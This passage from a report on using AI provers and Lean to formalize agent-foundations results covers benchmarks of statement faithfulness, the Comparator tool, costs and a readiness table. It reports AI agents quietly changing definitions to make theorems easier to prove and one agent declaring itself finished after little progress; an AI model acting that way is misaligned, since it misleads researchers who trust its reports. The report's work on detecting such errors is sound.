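A definition can also be too weak, which an existence lemma won't detect. Someone who is stuck on a proof might redefine "obeys" as `∃ r, act r = Action.off`, which requires only that the agent switch off on some input. An agent that switches off only when nobody has asked it to would then count as obedient. To catch this, one can pick an agent that clearly disobeys and try to prove that it fails the definition.

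Sometimes a formal definition captures a related notion instead of the intended one, as when the Agda wrapper type made "provable" equivalent to "true". Trying to prove that some true statement is unprovable would have exposed this mistake, but checking the derivability conditions would not have.

A formalization can also assume the hard part of a proof instead of proving it. The axiom audit misses this if the assumption is a hypothesis of the theorem or a field of a structure.

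### How often AI systems change the statement

The easiest way to test an AI system's translation of mathematics into Lean is to check whether it compiles. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites three papers from the same year that measured how many of the translations that compile also mean what was intended.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks, without proofs, into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with search tools and access to Lean's error messages, produced code that compiled for 87.2 percent of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7 percent. Human reviewers checked every rejected translation and confirmed that for 23.8 percent of the 227 statements, the agent's code compiled but was wrong.

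One of these statements was about when a complex function has a logarithm. One condition is that the function takes every loop to a loop that can be shrunk to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version required only that some shrinkable loop exist, which is always true because a constant loop is one. Access to error messages made such mistakes more common. It raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but the judges rejected almost half of the additional translations that compiled.

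The second paper, *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), uses 178 harder theorems, at postgraduate to research level, and requires both statements and proofs. It tests the results with "shadows", which are consequences of a theorem that together imply it. For the modal fixed point theorem, the shadows could be that a solution exists and that any two solutions are equivalent. A translation passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it. A translation that left out uniqueness would fail because it would not imply the second shadow, and one with an extra claim would fail because the shadows would not imply it.

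The best system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and an add-on for Lean, produced code that compiled for 61.8 percent of the theorems, but only 11.2 percent passed the test. The test seems reliable, since it agreed with expert judgments in 98.8 percent of cases. On shorter undergraduate problems, the gap between compiling and passing averaged only 2.1 percentage points across 16 models. The gap is probably wider on the harder theorems because they needed an average of 4.5 auxiliary declarations each, while the undergraduate problems needed none.

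The third paper, *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026), examines three AI-written Lean versions of whole textbooks. According to an AI judge, 42, 25 and 18 percent of the formal statements differed in meaning from their sources. The 25 percent figure is the least informative, because for that project the judge mostly compared Lean code with descriptions that the same AI system had written. For the 42 percent project, two authors rechecked 20 verdicts and agreed with 18. In the other two, the judge had rejected a faithful statement.

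The project with the highest error rate had no `sorry` and no extra axioms. Some of its definitions included only one part of a multi-part definition, and some theorems had hypotheses that weren't in the book. It replaced a theorem about n × n matrices for every n with seven theorems, one for each n from 1 to 7. Mathlib lacks most of the project's subject, numerical methods for differential equations. Meek and colleagues suggest this may explain why it had a higher error rate than the combinatorics project, where the rate was 18 percent.

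Newer models do much better on textbook statements. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools, and about 95 percent of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2, as judge, rejected 54 of these, but two other AI systems reviewed the 54 more closely and classified only four as translation errors. The result is less certain than it looks because Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers and nobody reviewed the translations GPT-5.2 had accepted.

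It also points to a difficulty with AI judges. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, f the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

As the translator gets more accurate, a larger share of the judge's alarms are false. If the judge flags 10 percent of correct translations and misses 10 percent of incorrect ones, 79 percent of its alarms are right when the translator errs 30 percent of the time, but only 8 percent are right when it errs 1 percent of the time.

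Theorems in agent foundations resemble the harder material because they need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have. The current error rate on such theorems is uncertain, since Han and colleagues and Meek and colleagues used models that are no longer the strongest. More recently, in November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested their system, which ran on open-weight models, on 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. Between 97 and 99 percent of its statements compiled, but only 57 to 62 percent were faithful.

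People who work with coding agents have noticed similar problems. A 2026 proposal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, reports that Claude Code occasionally changed definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a researcher describes using the same agent in 2025 to mechanize a paper on concurrent programs. The agent rarely misunderstood a concept, but when it did, Lean reported no error, and the agent wrote the misunderstanding into comments it later relied on. The researcher thought these rare mistakes probably made the project slower than working by hand. Mathematicians supplied the target statements for Claude's 2026 mechanization of Fermat's Last Theorem. Jana and colleagues report that expert reviewers of that project found Claude good at repairing individual proofs but poor at writing definitions.

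### Fixing the target before the proof

One protection against altered definitions is to write the statement first and stop the prover from changing it. Lean's developers built a tool for this, Comparator. A person writes a file called `Challenge.lean` that contains the definitions and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The prover, human or AI, supplies `Solution.lean`. As Reservoir's *Comparator* explains, the tool then does the following:

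1. It builds both files in a sandbox, so that code in the solution can't interfere with the check.
2. It compares the theorem's statement in the two files, together with every definition that the statement depends on.
3. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.
4. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through a second kernel.

If a prover added a hypothesis to the shutdown theorem or altered `Cooperative`, the solution would fail at step 2. But if `Challenge.lean` already contained the faulty version of `Cooperative`, the solution would pass, because Comparator takes that file as given.

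A target file can also leave a definition for the prover to fill in. Comparator then checks the definition's name and type, but not whether it is what the author wanted. Reservoir gives the example of a challenge to find a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The author hopes for "true" or "false", but a prover can answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself.

In the shutdown example, a prover who could choose the class might choose the empty one. Requiring a proof that the class has a member would rule that out, but the prover could then choose "all agents that switch off when asked", which makes the theorem trivial. Reservoir therefore advises that a person or another program always check such definitions.

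Reservoir's *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* shows how much reading the method can save. It covers Levent Alpöge's 2026 disproof of a form of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. A reader has to check only `Challenge.lean`, which counts such pairs and states the theorem using only Mathlib, and Comparator checks the rest. The benchmark in Reservoir's *lean eval* also keeps the statement in files that solvers aren't supposed to edit. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* recommends writing a challenge file even after a proof is finished, because it gives readers a version of the statement that is easy to inspect.

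The method works best when the statement is short and its definitions come from a trusted library. A target file for logical inductors would need new definitions of markets, traders and polynomial time. Its reader would have to check details such as whether a trader receives the day's number in unary or binary.

Sanity-check lemmas help. For logical inductors, one could prove that the trader who buys a share each time the price of φ halves counts as a polynomial-time trader, which a definition with the number in binary might exclude. The two-way test that Han and colleagues use is stronger, but it needs a correct formal statement to start from, which doesn't exist for a theorem that nobody has mechanized. Two people could instead write the definitions independently and prove the versions equivalent. That would catch a slip by one person, but not a misreading that both share.

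Chen and colleagues divide the work among AI agents. One agent writes the statement and its definitions, checks them against the source, and revises them until they pass. The main statement is then locked, and other agents look for the proof. They may introduce intermediate claims, but a claim gets a second check of its meaning only when they ask for one. Skipping the check on a routine claim can waste effort, but it can't change the main theorem. Locking the statement prevents the proving agents from making the theorem easier, but it can't correct a statement that was wrong from the start. About 40 percent of the statements in the test were unfaithful.

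### Making statements easier for people to review

*ECONCSLIB* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library that formalizes research papers in economics and computation. AI wrote almost all of the library, which in July 2026 had 20 complete papers and nearly a million lines of code. Nobody could read all of that, so each paper has a short file, `PaperInterface.lean`, with only its definitions and theorem statements. A review page shows each statement from the paper next to its Lean version and a translation of the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, made by an AI system that hasn't seen the paper. A reviewer marks whether the three versions match, and the library records who approved which version of the code.

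The back-translation helps reviewers who read Lean slowly, but it doesn't show how the terms it names are defined. One theorem states that a quantity is convex, using the library's own definition, `JensenConvex`. The theorem can look right on the review page even if that definition is wrong. Proving `JensenConvex` equivalent to Mathlib's definition of convexity would show that it is right, but a newly invented concept has no existing definition to compare against. Garg admits being unable to tell whether the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing under uncertainty, is exactly right.

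So far, people have made little use of the review page, and the library relies mostly on AI judges. Those judges run on the same kind of agent that wrote the code, so they may share its misunderstandings. Garg reports that most of the project's errors arise in translation, for instance when an agent assumes an intermediate step in a theorem's statement instead of proving it. Bei and colleagues are building a separate library, also called EconCSLib, in which a Lean expert writes the main definitions and statements and AI helps with the proofs. This makes the library more trustworthy but takes more expert time.

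### A proposal to mechanize AI safety mathematics

The 2026 proposal on Manifund would apply several of these safeguards to AI safety. Its author, who trained as a mathematician and has some experience with Lean, planned to work alone. Possible material includes work by John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and the research organization LawZero, as well as older MIRI work such as quantilizers and logical induction. The author would also ask researchers which results they want to see in Lean.

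For each result, the author would first write by hand a short article in ordinary mathematical language, with only the definitions and the theorem or conjecture. The author would then write, also by hand, a Lean target file that follows the article closely, with sanity-check lemmas and a `sorry` for every nontrivial proof. AI systems would supply most of the proofs, and Comparator would check them against the target file. A reader could then trust a result after reading the article and the target file and running Comparator.

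The proposed budget ranged from $7,000 for two months to $30,000 for six months. Most of the money was for the author's salary, with $200 to $500 a month for AI subscriptions and computing. The project had no bids in late July 2026. It is unclear whether anyone has funded it since, and it doesn't appear to have published any Lean files.

The author expects AI systems to become very good at proofs but doubts that people will be able to trust their translations of statements, which can't be checked as robustly as proofs. Writing the statements by hand is practical when they are short compared with their proofs. The author also concedes that a lack of proofs isn't the field's main obstacle. Good definitions and conjectures are scarcer, and nobody has a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system. The author therefore sees much of the project's value in the skills and tools it would leave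 for later work, such as paying bounties for proofs.

### Whether the definitions are ready

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, argues in *Agent foundations* that the field uses mathematical methods to study something in the real world, which sets it apart from both ordinary mathematics and ordinary science. Its researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair compares it to the study of computation, where people could prove useful theorems without going back to experiments once Turing and others had found a definition that captured what computers do. On this view, agent foundations does not yet have an equivalent definition. A Lean library built today might preserve definitions that researchers will soon abandon.

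A commenter on Altair's post goes further, arguing that mathematics gives a feeling of certainty that is unjustified until someone has shown that the model fits the problem. The commenter says that most elegant structures never turn out to describe anything, and that computation may have been unusually easy to define. The commenter would test theories of agency on people and current AI systems. Another commenter answers that Turing machines, information theory and much of relativity came from thinking about first principles, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. The first commenter replies that such theories succeeded only after scientists tested them against observations and corrected them.

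A proof assistant can't settle this dispute, because it checks what follows from a definition, not whether real agents fit it. But a failed proof can reveal other problems with a definition. The researcher at Galois tried to prove that an operation was associative, found that it wasn't, and traced the failure to an unsuitable data type. The definition and much of the code had to change. Garg's project found that a strict inequality in one published theorem holds only if certain probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, a condition the paper had not stated. The faulty continuity axiom in Li's utility theorem is a similar case.

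In each of these cases, people already knew what should be true of the concept, and the definition or theorem didn't guarantee it. People also know what should be true of quantilizers, logical inductors and reflective oracles, and their definitions have been stable for years, so the objection that mechanization comes too early has little force for them. Altair's worry applies to notions such as *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, because researchers don't yet agree on what a definition should imply. Lean can still help them compare proposals by examining whether any agent satisfies each one, whether an obviously uncooperative agent does, and whether a corrigible agent's successor must also be corrigible. Researchers still have to decide which answers a good definition should give.

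## What automated provers can now take over

Once the definitions are chosen, AI systems can now do much of the remaining work. They can mechanize a proof that already exists on paper, and they sometimes prove conjectures that nobody had proved. They are much less reliable at finding the right definitions, which people still have to choose.

### Conjectures that AI systems have proved

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Nobody has to read the proof's 17 million lines, but somebody has to make sure that they prove the right statement, and experts had done most of that work in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the development of the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore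 needed only a day to certify the proof, using two programs to confirm that its statement matched Mathlib's. Few definitions from agent foundations are in any library, so a proof about logical inductors could take longer to certify even if it were far shorter.

By 1 August 2026, OpenAI had published Lean-checked solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) puts the cost at less than $2,000 per problem, while The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* puts it at roughly $2,000 for all ten. Willison adds that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

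OpenAI's October release gives a better idea of the success rate. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model worked on about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Most results took about three hours of computing on average. If each family covers roughly one problem, the model made publishable progress on about one problem in eleven.

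Xena reports that around 45 percent of the 722 papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But a paper's Lean code doesn't always cover its main theorem. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon, Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and estimates that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main result. One of these papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed that it was more than that.

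An earlier system, AlphaProof Nexus, which searches for proofs directly in Lean, had lower success rates. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus settled 9 of 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. Someone who gave a current system ten open conjectures from agent foundations should therefore not count on more than one or two proofs, though the rate would depend heavily on the conjectures chosen.

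### Mechanizing a proof that already exists

Mechanizing a known proof is more predictable, because the system has an argument to follow. Several projects from 2026 show what it costs.

In *Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4*, Freer (2026) used Claude and GPT models in mechanizing three different proofs of a theorem from probability. The theorem states that if the order of an infinite sequence of random observations makes no difference to their probabilities, the sequence behaves as if chance had first picked a distribution and then drawn each observation from it independently. For example, someone who thinks the order of coin flips doesn't matter is reasoning as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias. All three proofs had to reach the same intermediate result before a shared final step, so each was a check on the others.

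The repository *Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research* contains two projects, one on equations from plasma physics and one on a vanishing theorem of Grothendieck's. People chose the theorems, fixed the definitions and audited the final statements, while AI agents wrote the code. *From Agents to Axioms* describes FormalSLT, a library on statistical learning theory, which studies how well a learner's results on examples carry over to new cases. In a run of almost 62 hours, agents proposed 67 changes to this library, and the project accepted 60 after automatic checks, including an axiom audit.

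Zhang, Sun and colleagues mechanized seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. In their system, one agent first writes a skeleton in which every statement compiles and every proof is a `sorry` placeholder. Another agent compares the main statements with the paper. Further agents then prove the lemmas in parallel, starting with those that don't depend on any unproved result. Each agent can edit only its own part of the file, so a mistake in one proof can't damage another.

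In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao et al., 2026), one system took about 45 minutes to answer an open question in algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014, and a second then spent about 80 hours writing the proof in Lean. People helped the second system only by supplying the text of paywalled papers. The paper also describes a larger project, in which the AI system Gauss mechanized the proofs of the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions. Gauss started from a detailed plan prepared by people for dimension 8, but worked from the original paper for dimension 24.

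| Project | Lines of Lean | Time | Reported or estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Finetti's theorem | over 42,000 | three months | not given |
| Plasma equations | 10,445 | 10 days | about $6,300 |
| Grothendieck's theorem | 5,061 | 35 days | about $15,000 |
| FormalSLT | 20,080 in the whole library | 62 hours for one run | not given |
| Seven theorems on Erdős problems | about 23,000 | 64 hours | $1,070 |
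| Anderson's problem | about 19,000 | 80 hours | about $100 in subscription fees |
| One paper in Garg's economics library | 388 to 142,131 | just under a week's quota | about $900 |
| Sphere packing | about 200,000 | not given | not given |

The costs leave out people's time and aren't directly comparable. Ju and colleagues used about 70 percent of one week's quota on three $200-a-month subscriptions, or roughly $100. Paying by the token costs much more. Garg also used a subscription for the economics library, but calculated that the usage up to early June 2026 would have cost $16,416 at pay-as-you-go prices. The library then had 13 papers, with about five more in progress, so the average is around $900 per paper, including those in progress.

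The Erdős project cost about 5 cents a line and Grothendieck's theorem about $3, so the number of lines is a poor guide to cost. Automation still saves a lot of labor. Ju and colleagues estimate that an experienced person writes 150 to 250 lines of Lean a day, so their 19,000 lines would have taken one person about four to six months of full-time work. A proof that logical inductors exist might be of similar length, in which case the computing would probably cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.

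Expert advice still speeds up the work. When three gaps remained in the proof for Anderson's problem, Ju and colleagues continued the project in two separate copies. The copy given a mathematician's written sketch finished in 2 hours 12 minutes, while the copy without help took 3 hours 43 minutes. The system with the sketch didn't follow the suggested route, but it used some of the intermediate facts.

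In Garg's library, the formalizations of two papers, one on auctions and one on fair division, are incomplete. Both need results from computational complexity that Lean's libraries don't yet contain, and so do the theorems about what logical inductors learn.

The other difficulty is that Lean assigns a value even to expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. For example, it sets the sum of a divergent series of real numbers to 0. One of the Erdős theorems puts an upper bound on a sum, and its first Lean version held for divergent series only because Lean set their sums to 0. The agents noticed the problem and added a condition that the series converges. Lean also sets the least upper bound of an unbounded set of real numbers to 0. If a definition of logical inductors measured a trader's gains by their least upper bound, an unlimited profit would count as zero. A safe definition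 needs an explicit condition on whether the gains are bounded.

### A logic library written with and without AI

Saitou and Noguchi wrote their proofs by hand from 2023 to 2025, whereas most of the later work with Claude took about three weeks. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the later work could build on the provability predicate, the derivability conditions and much of the modal logic, all of which Saitou and Noguchi had already mechanized.

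The later proofs also suited an AI system. Many proofs in logic go by induction on how a formula is built up, with one case for each connective or rule. On paper, logicians prove a few representative cases and leave the rest to the reader, but Lean requires every case. Saitou and Noguchi saw little value in a person writing them all out, since such proofs usually need no new idea once someone has chosen the induction.

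They also gave the AI system more freedom, with a theorem about *Goodstein sequences*. Such a sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with the exponents in base 2 as well. The next term comes from replacing every 2 by 3 and subtracting 1, the one after that from replacing every 3 by 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. The sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, while the one starting from 4 takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps to reach 0. Every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0, but PA can't prove this.

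The system produced a Lean proof of this unprovability result, with no `sorry` and no extra axioms, but Saitou and Noguchi don't count it among their results, because a person was still checking the definitions and statements. This check is essential because a coding error could make the arithmetical sentence meant to express "every Goodstein sequence reaches 0" false. The theorem would then be trivial, since PA proves no false sentences.

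### New theorems about attention heads

AI systems have also found new theorems in a subject close to AI safety. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) studies how many *attention heads* a single-layer model needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of n bits. Attention heads are the components a language model uses to combine information from different parts of its input.

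A head computes a weighted average. The weight it gives to position i depends on the bit xᵢ, which is 0 or 1, so the weight is a constant plus a multiple of xᵢ. The same is true of the weight times the value at that position. Each head therefore contributes a fraction

(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b) / (c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ + d),

whose denominator is always positive. A model with H heads adds up H such fractions and a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Multiplying the total by all the denominators leaves its sign unchanged and turns it into a polynomial of degree at most H. So if a function can be computed only from the sign of a polynomial of degree k or more, it needs at least k heads.

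This bound is exact for functions that depend only on how many bits are 1. The number of heads needed equals the number of times the answer changes as the count of 1s goes from 0 to n. "More than half the bits are 1" changes once and needs one head. With at least two bits, "exactly one bit is 1" changes twice and needs two. "The number of 1s is odd" changes at every step and needs n.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found these results in just over nine and a half hours, with no input after the first prompt, and took another 22 minutes to mechanize the core results in Lean. The researchers had already put considerable effort into stating the problem and specifying the exact model. In trial runs where the agent was given only a goal, it had made little progress before reporting that it was finished. After the main run, the researchers selected the theorems, checked that the Lean statements matched them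 and reorganized the code. They also thought of asking for a function that needs more heads than the polynomial bound requires. The agent found one with 128 bits within seven minutes, and later one with 10.

For Anderson's problem the proportions were reversed. Finding the proof took 45 minutes, and mechanizing it took 80 hours. The difference probably comes from what the libraries already contained. The attention theorems need little more than algebra with polynomials and fractions, whereas the solution to Anderson's problem relies on results from six papers, which the system also had to mechanize. Quantilizers resemble the attention theorems in this respect, while logical inductors are closer to Anderson's problem.

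The team writes on its Manifund funding page that automated research can produce results that look convincing but are subtly wrong, so it combines this research with Lean, whose kernel removes the risk for mathematical claims. The team thinks the project is most likely to fail because the agents need so much guidance that using them is no better than ordinary research, or because results about single components don't combine into a theory of whole models. The second concern remains because the theorems so far cover only a single layer.

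### Four questions about readiness

Whether a problem is ready for an automated prover depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Are the definitions stable?
2. Can someone state the theorem with existing libraries and at most about a page of new definitions?
3. Is there a proof on paper?
4. Can a person who knows the subject check the statement quickly?

Lean uses similar criteria for its benchmark of hard problems. Contributors should be able to state a problem mostly with Mathlib's definitions, plus perhaps a page or so of extra setup. The problem should preferably have a published solution already.

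The questions leave out whether the libraries contain every lemma that the proof needs, because a missing lemma mostly just adds computing time. Ju and colleagues' system supplied thousands of lines of missing background by itself, and the kernel checked them. But if the *statement* needs a new definition, a person has to check that definition.

In the table below, a result is "ready now" if the answer to all four questions is yes, or nearly so. A result must wait for library work if its statement needs more than a page of new definitions. Results in the last group have no precise statement yet. This sorting is a judgement made for this report, not a published ranking.

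| Result | Stable definitions | Can be stated now | Proof on paper | Quick to check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payor's lemma | yes | yes | yes | yes | ready now |
| Two FairBots cooperate | yes | yes | yes | yes | ready now |
| Stronger uniqueness for modal fixed points | yes | yes | yes | yes | ready now |
| Uniform version of Solovay's theorem | yes | already in Lean | yes | yes | ready now |
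| PA proves that IΣ₁ is consistent | yes | yes | yes | yes | ready now |
| Quantilizer cost bound | yes | yes | yes | yes | ready now |
| Shutdown argument | yes | yes | yes | yes | ready now |
| Duality for infradistributions | yes | with a short definition | yes | yes | ready now |
| Power-seeking theorems | yes | with about a page | yes | fairly | ready now |
| World models from behaviour | yes | partly | yes | no | after library work |
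| Theorems about all modal agents | yes | no | yes | fairly | after library work |
| Bounded Löb theorem | yes | partly | yes | no | after library work |
| Existence of reflective oracles | yes | no | yes | fairly | after library work |
| Debate with limits on time and memory | yes | no | yes, with a repair | no | after library work |
| Existence of logical inductors | yes | no | yes | no | after library work |
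| What logical inductors learn | yes | no | yes | no | after library work |
| Solomonoff induction and AIXI | yes | no | yes | no | after library work |
| Infra-Bayesian agents | mostly | no | yes | no | after library work |
| Safe self-modification in Botworld | yes | partly | partly | no | after library work |
| Payor's lemma for bounded proofs | partly | no | no | – | not yet stateable |
| Trust between logical inductors | no | no | no | – | not yet stateable |
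| Infra-Bayesian logic | no | no | no | – | not yet stateable |
| Corrigibility | no | no | no | – | not yet stateable |

The results that are ready now differ greatly in difficulty. Payor's lemma should take a few lines. The proof in PA that IΣ₁ is consistent needs partial truth predicates, which Saitou and Noguchi's library lacks, but it is ready because its *statement* needs only the existing provability predicate. An AI system could build the truth predicates, and any mistake in them would make the proof fail without changing the theorem. The same is true of the theorem that no finite list of axioms is equivalent to PA.

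The people who first proved these theorems could have their proofs formalized without learning much Lean. Taylor gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can follow to verify their own papers.

Adding a few shared definitions to the library would help automated provers with several of these results. A good definition of randomized programs that can consult an oracle, with a way to count their steps, would help with both reflective oracles and debate. Adding a notion of polynomial time would make it useful for logical inductors too. For theorems about agents that search for proofs, the most useful additions are a type for modal agents and a measure of proof length.

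AI systems can write much of this code, but whoever directs the work should care about more than whether it compiles. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become remarkably good at formal proof, but warn that a rush to formalize everything would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. Tau Ceti, a project on Lean's website, is one attempt to organize such work, in which people write roadmaps for a library on top of Mathlib and AI systems write and review the code. A roadmap for agent foundations could begin with the definitions just listed.

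**Open conjectures.** Most results in the table already have a proof on paper, but using a prover for research requires a precisely stated question whose answer is unknown. Two questions from neighbouring parts of logic come close to meeting this requirement. One is Carneiro's conjecture about unique typing in Lean. The other concerns Heyting arithmetic, which has the axioms of PA but not the principle "P or not P". Logicians have long looked for its provability logic, the counterpart of GL. A 2022 preprint announced a solution, but it was still under review when Saitou and Noguchi wrote their paper. They plan to mechanize the argument, which would settle whether it is correct.

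Even when a theorem can't yet be stated precisely, an AI system can help people refine the statement. In another of Ju and colleagues' experiments, mathematicians proposed conjectures in number theory without being sure they had the right conditions. The system proved the conjectures, showed that one assumption was unnecessary and replaced a vague condition with an explicit bound. When the mathematicians dropped a necessary condition, the system found a counterexample. Researchers could use a prover in the same way to look for uncooperative agents that satisfy a proposed definition of corrigibility.
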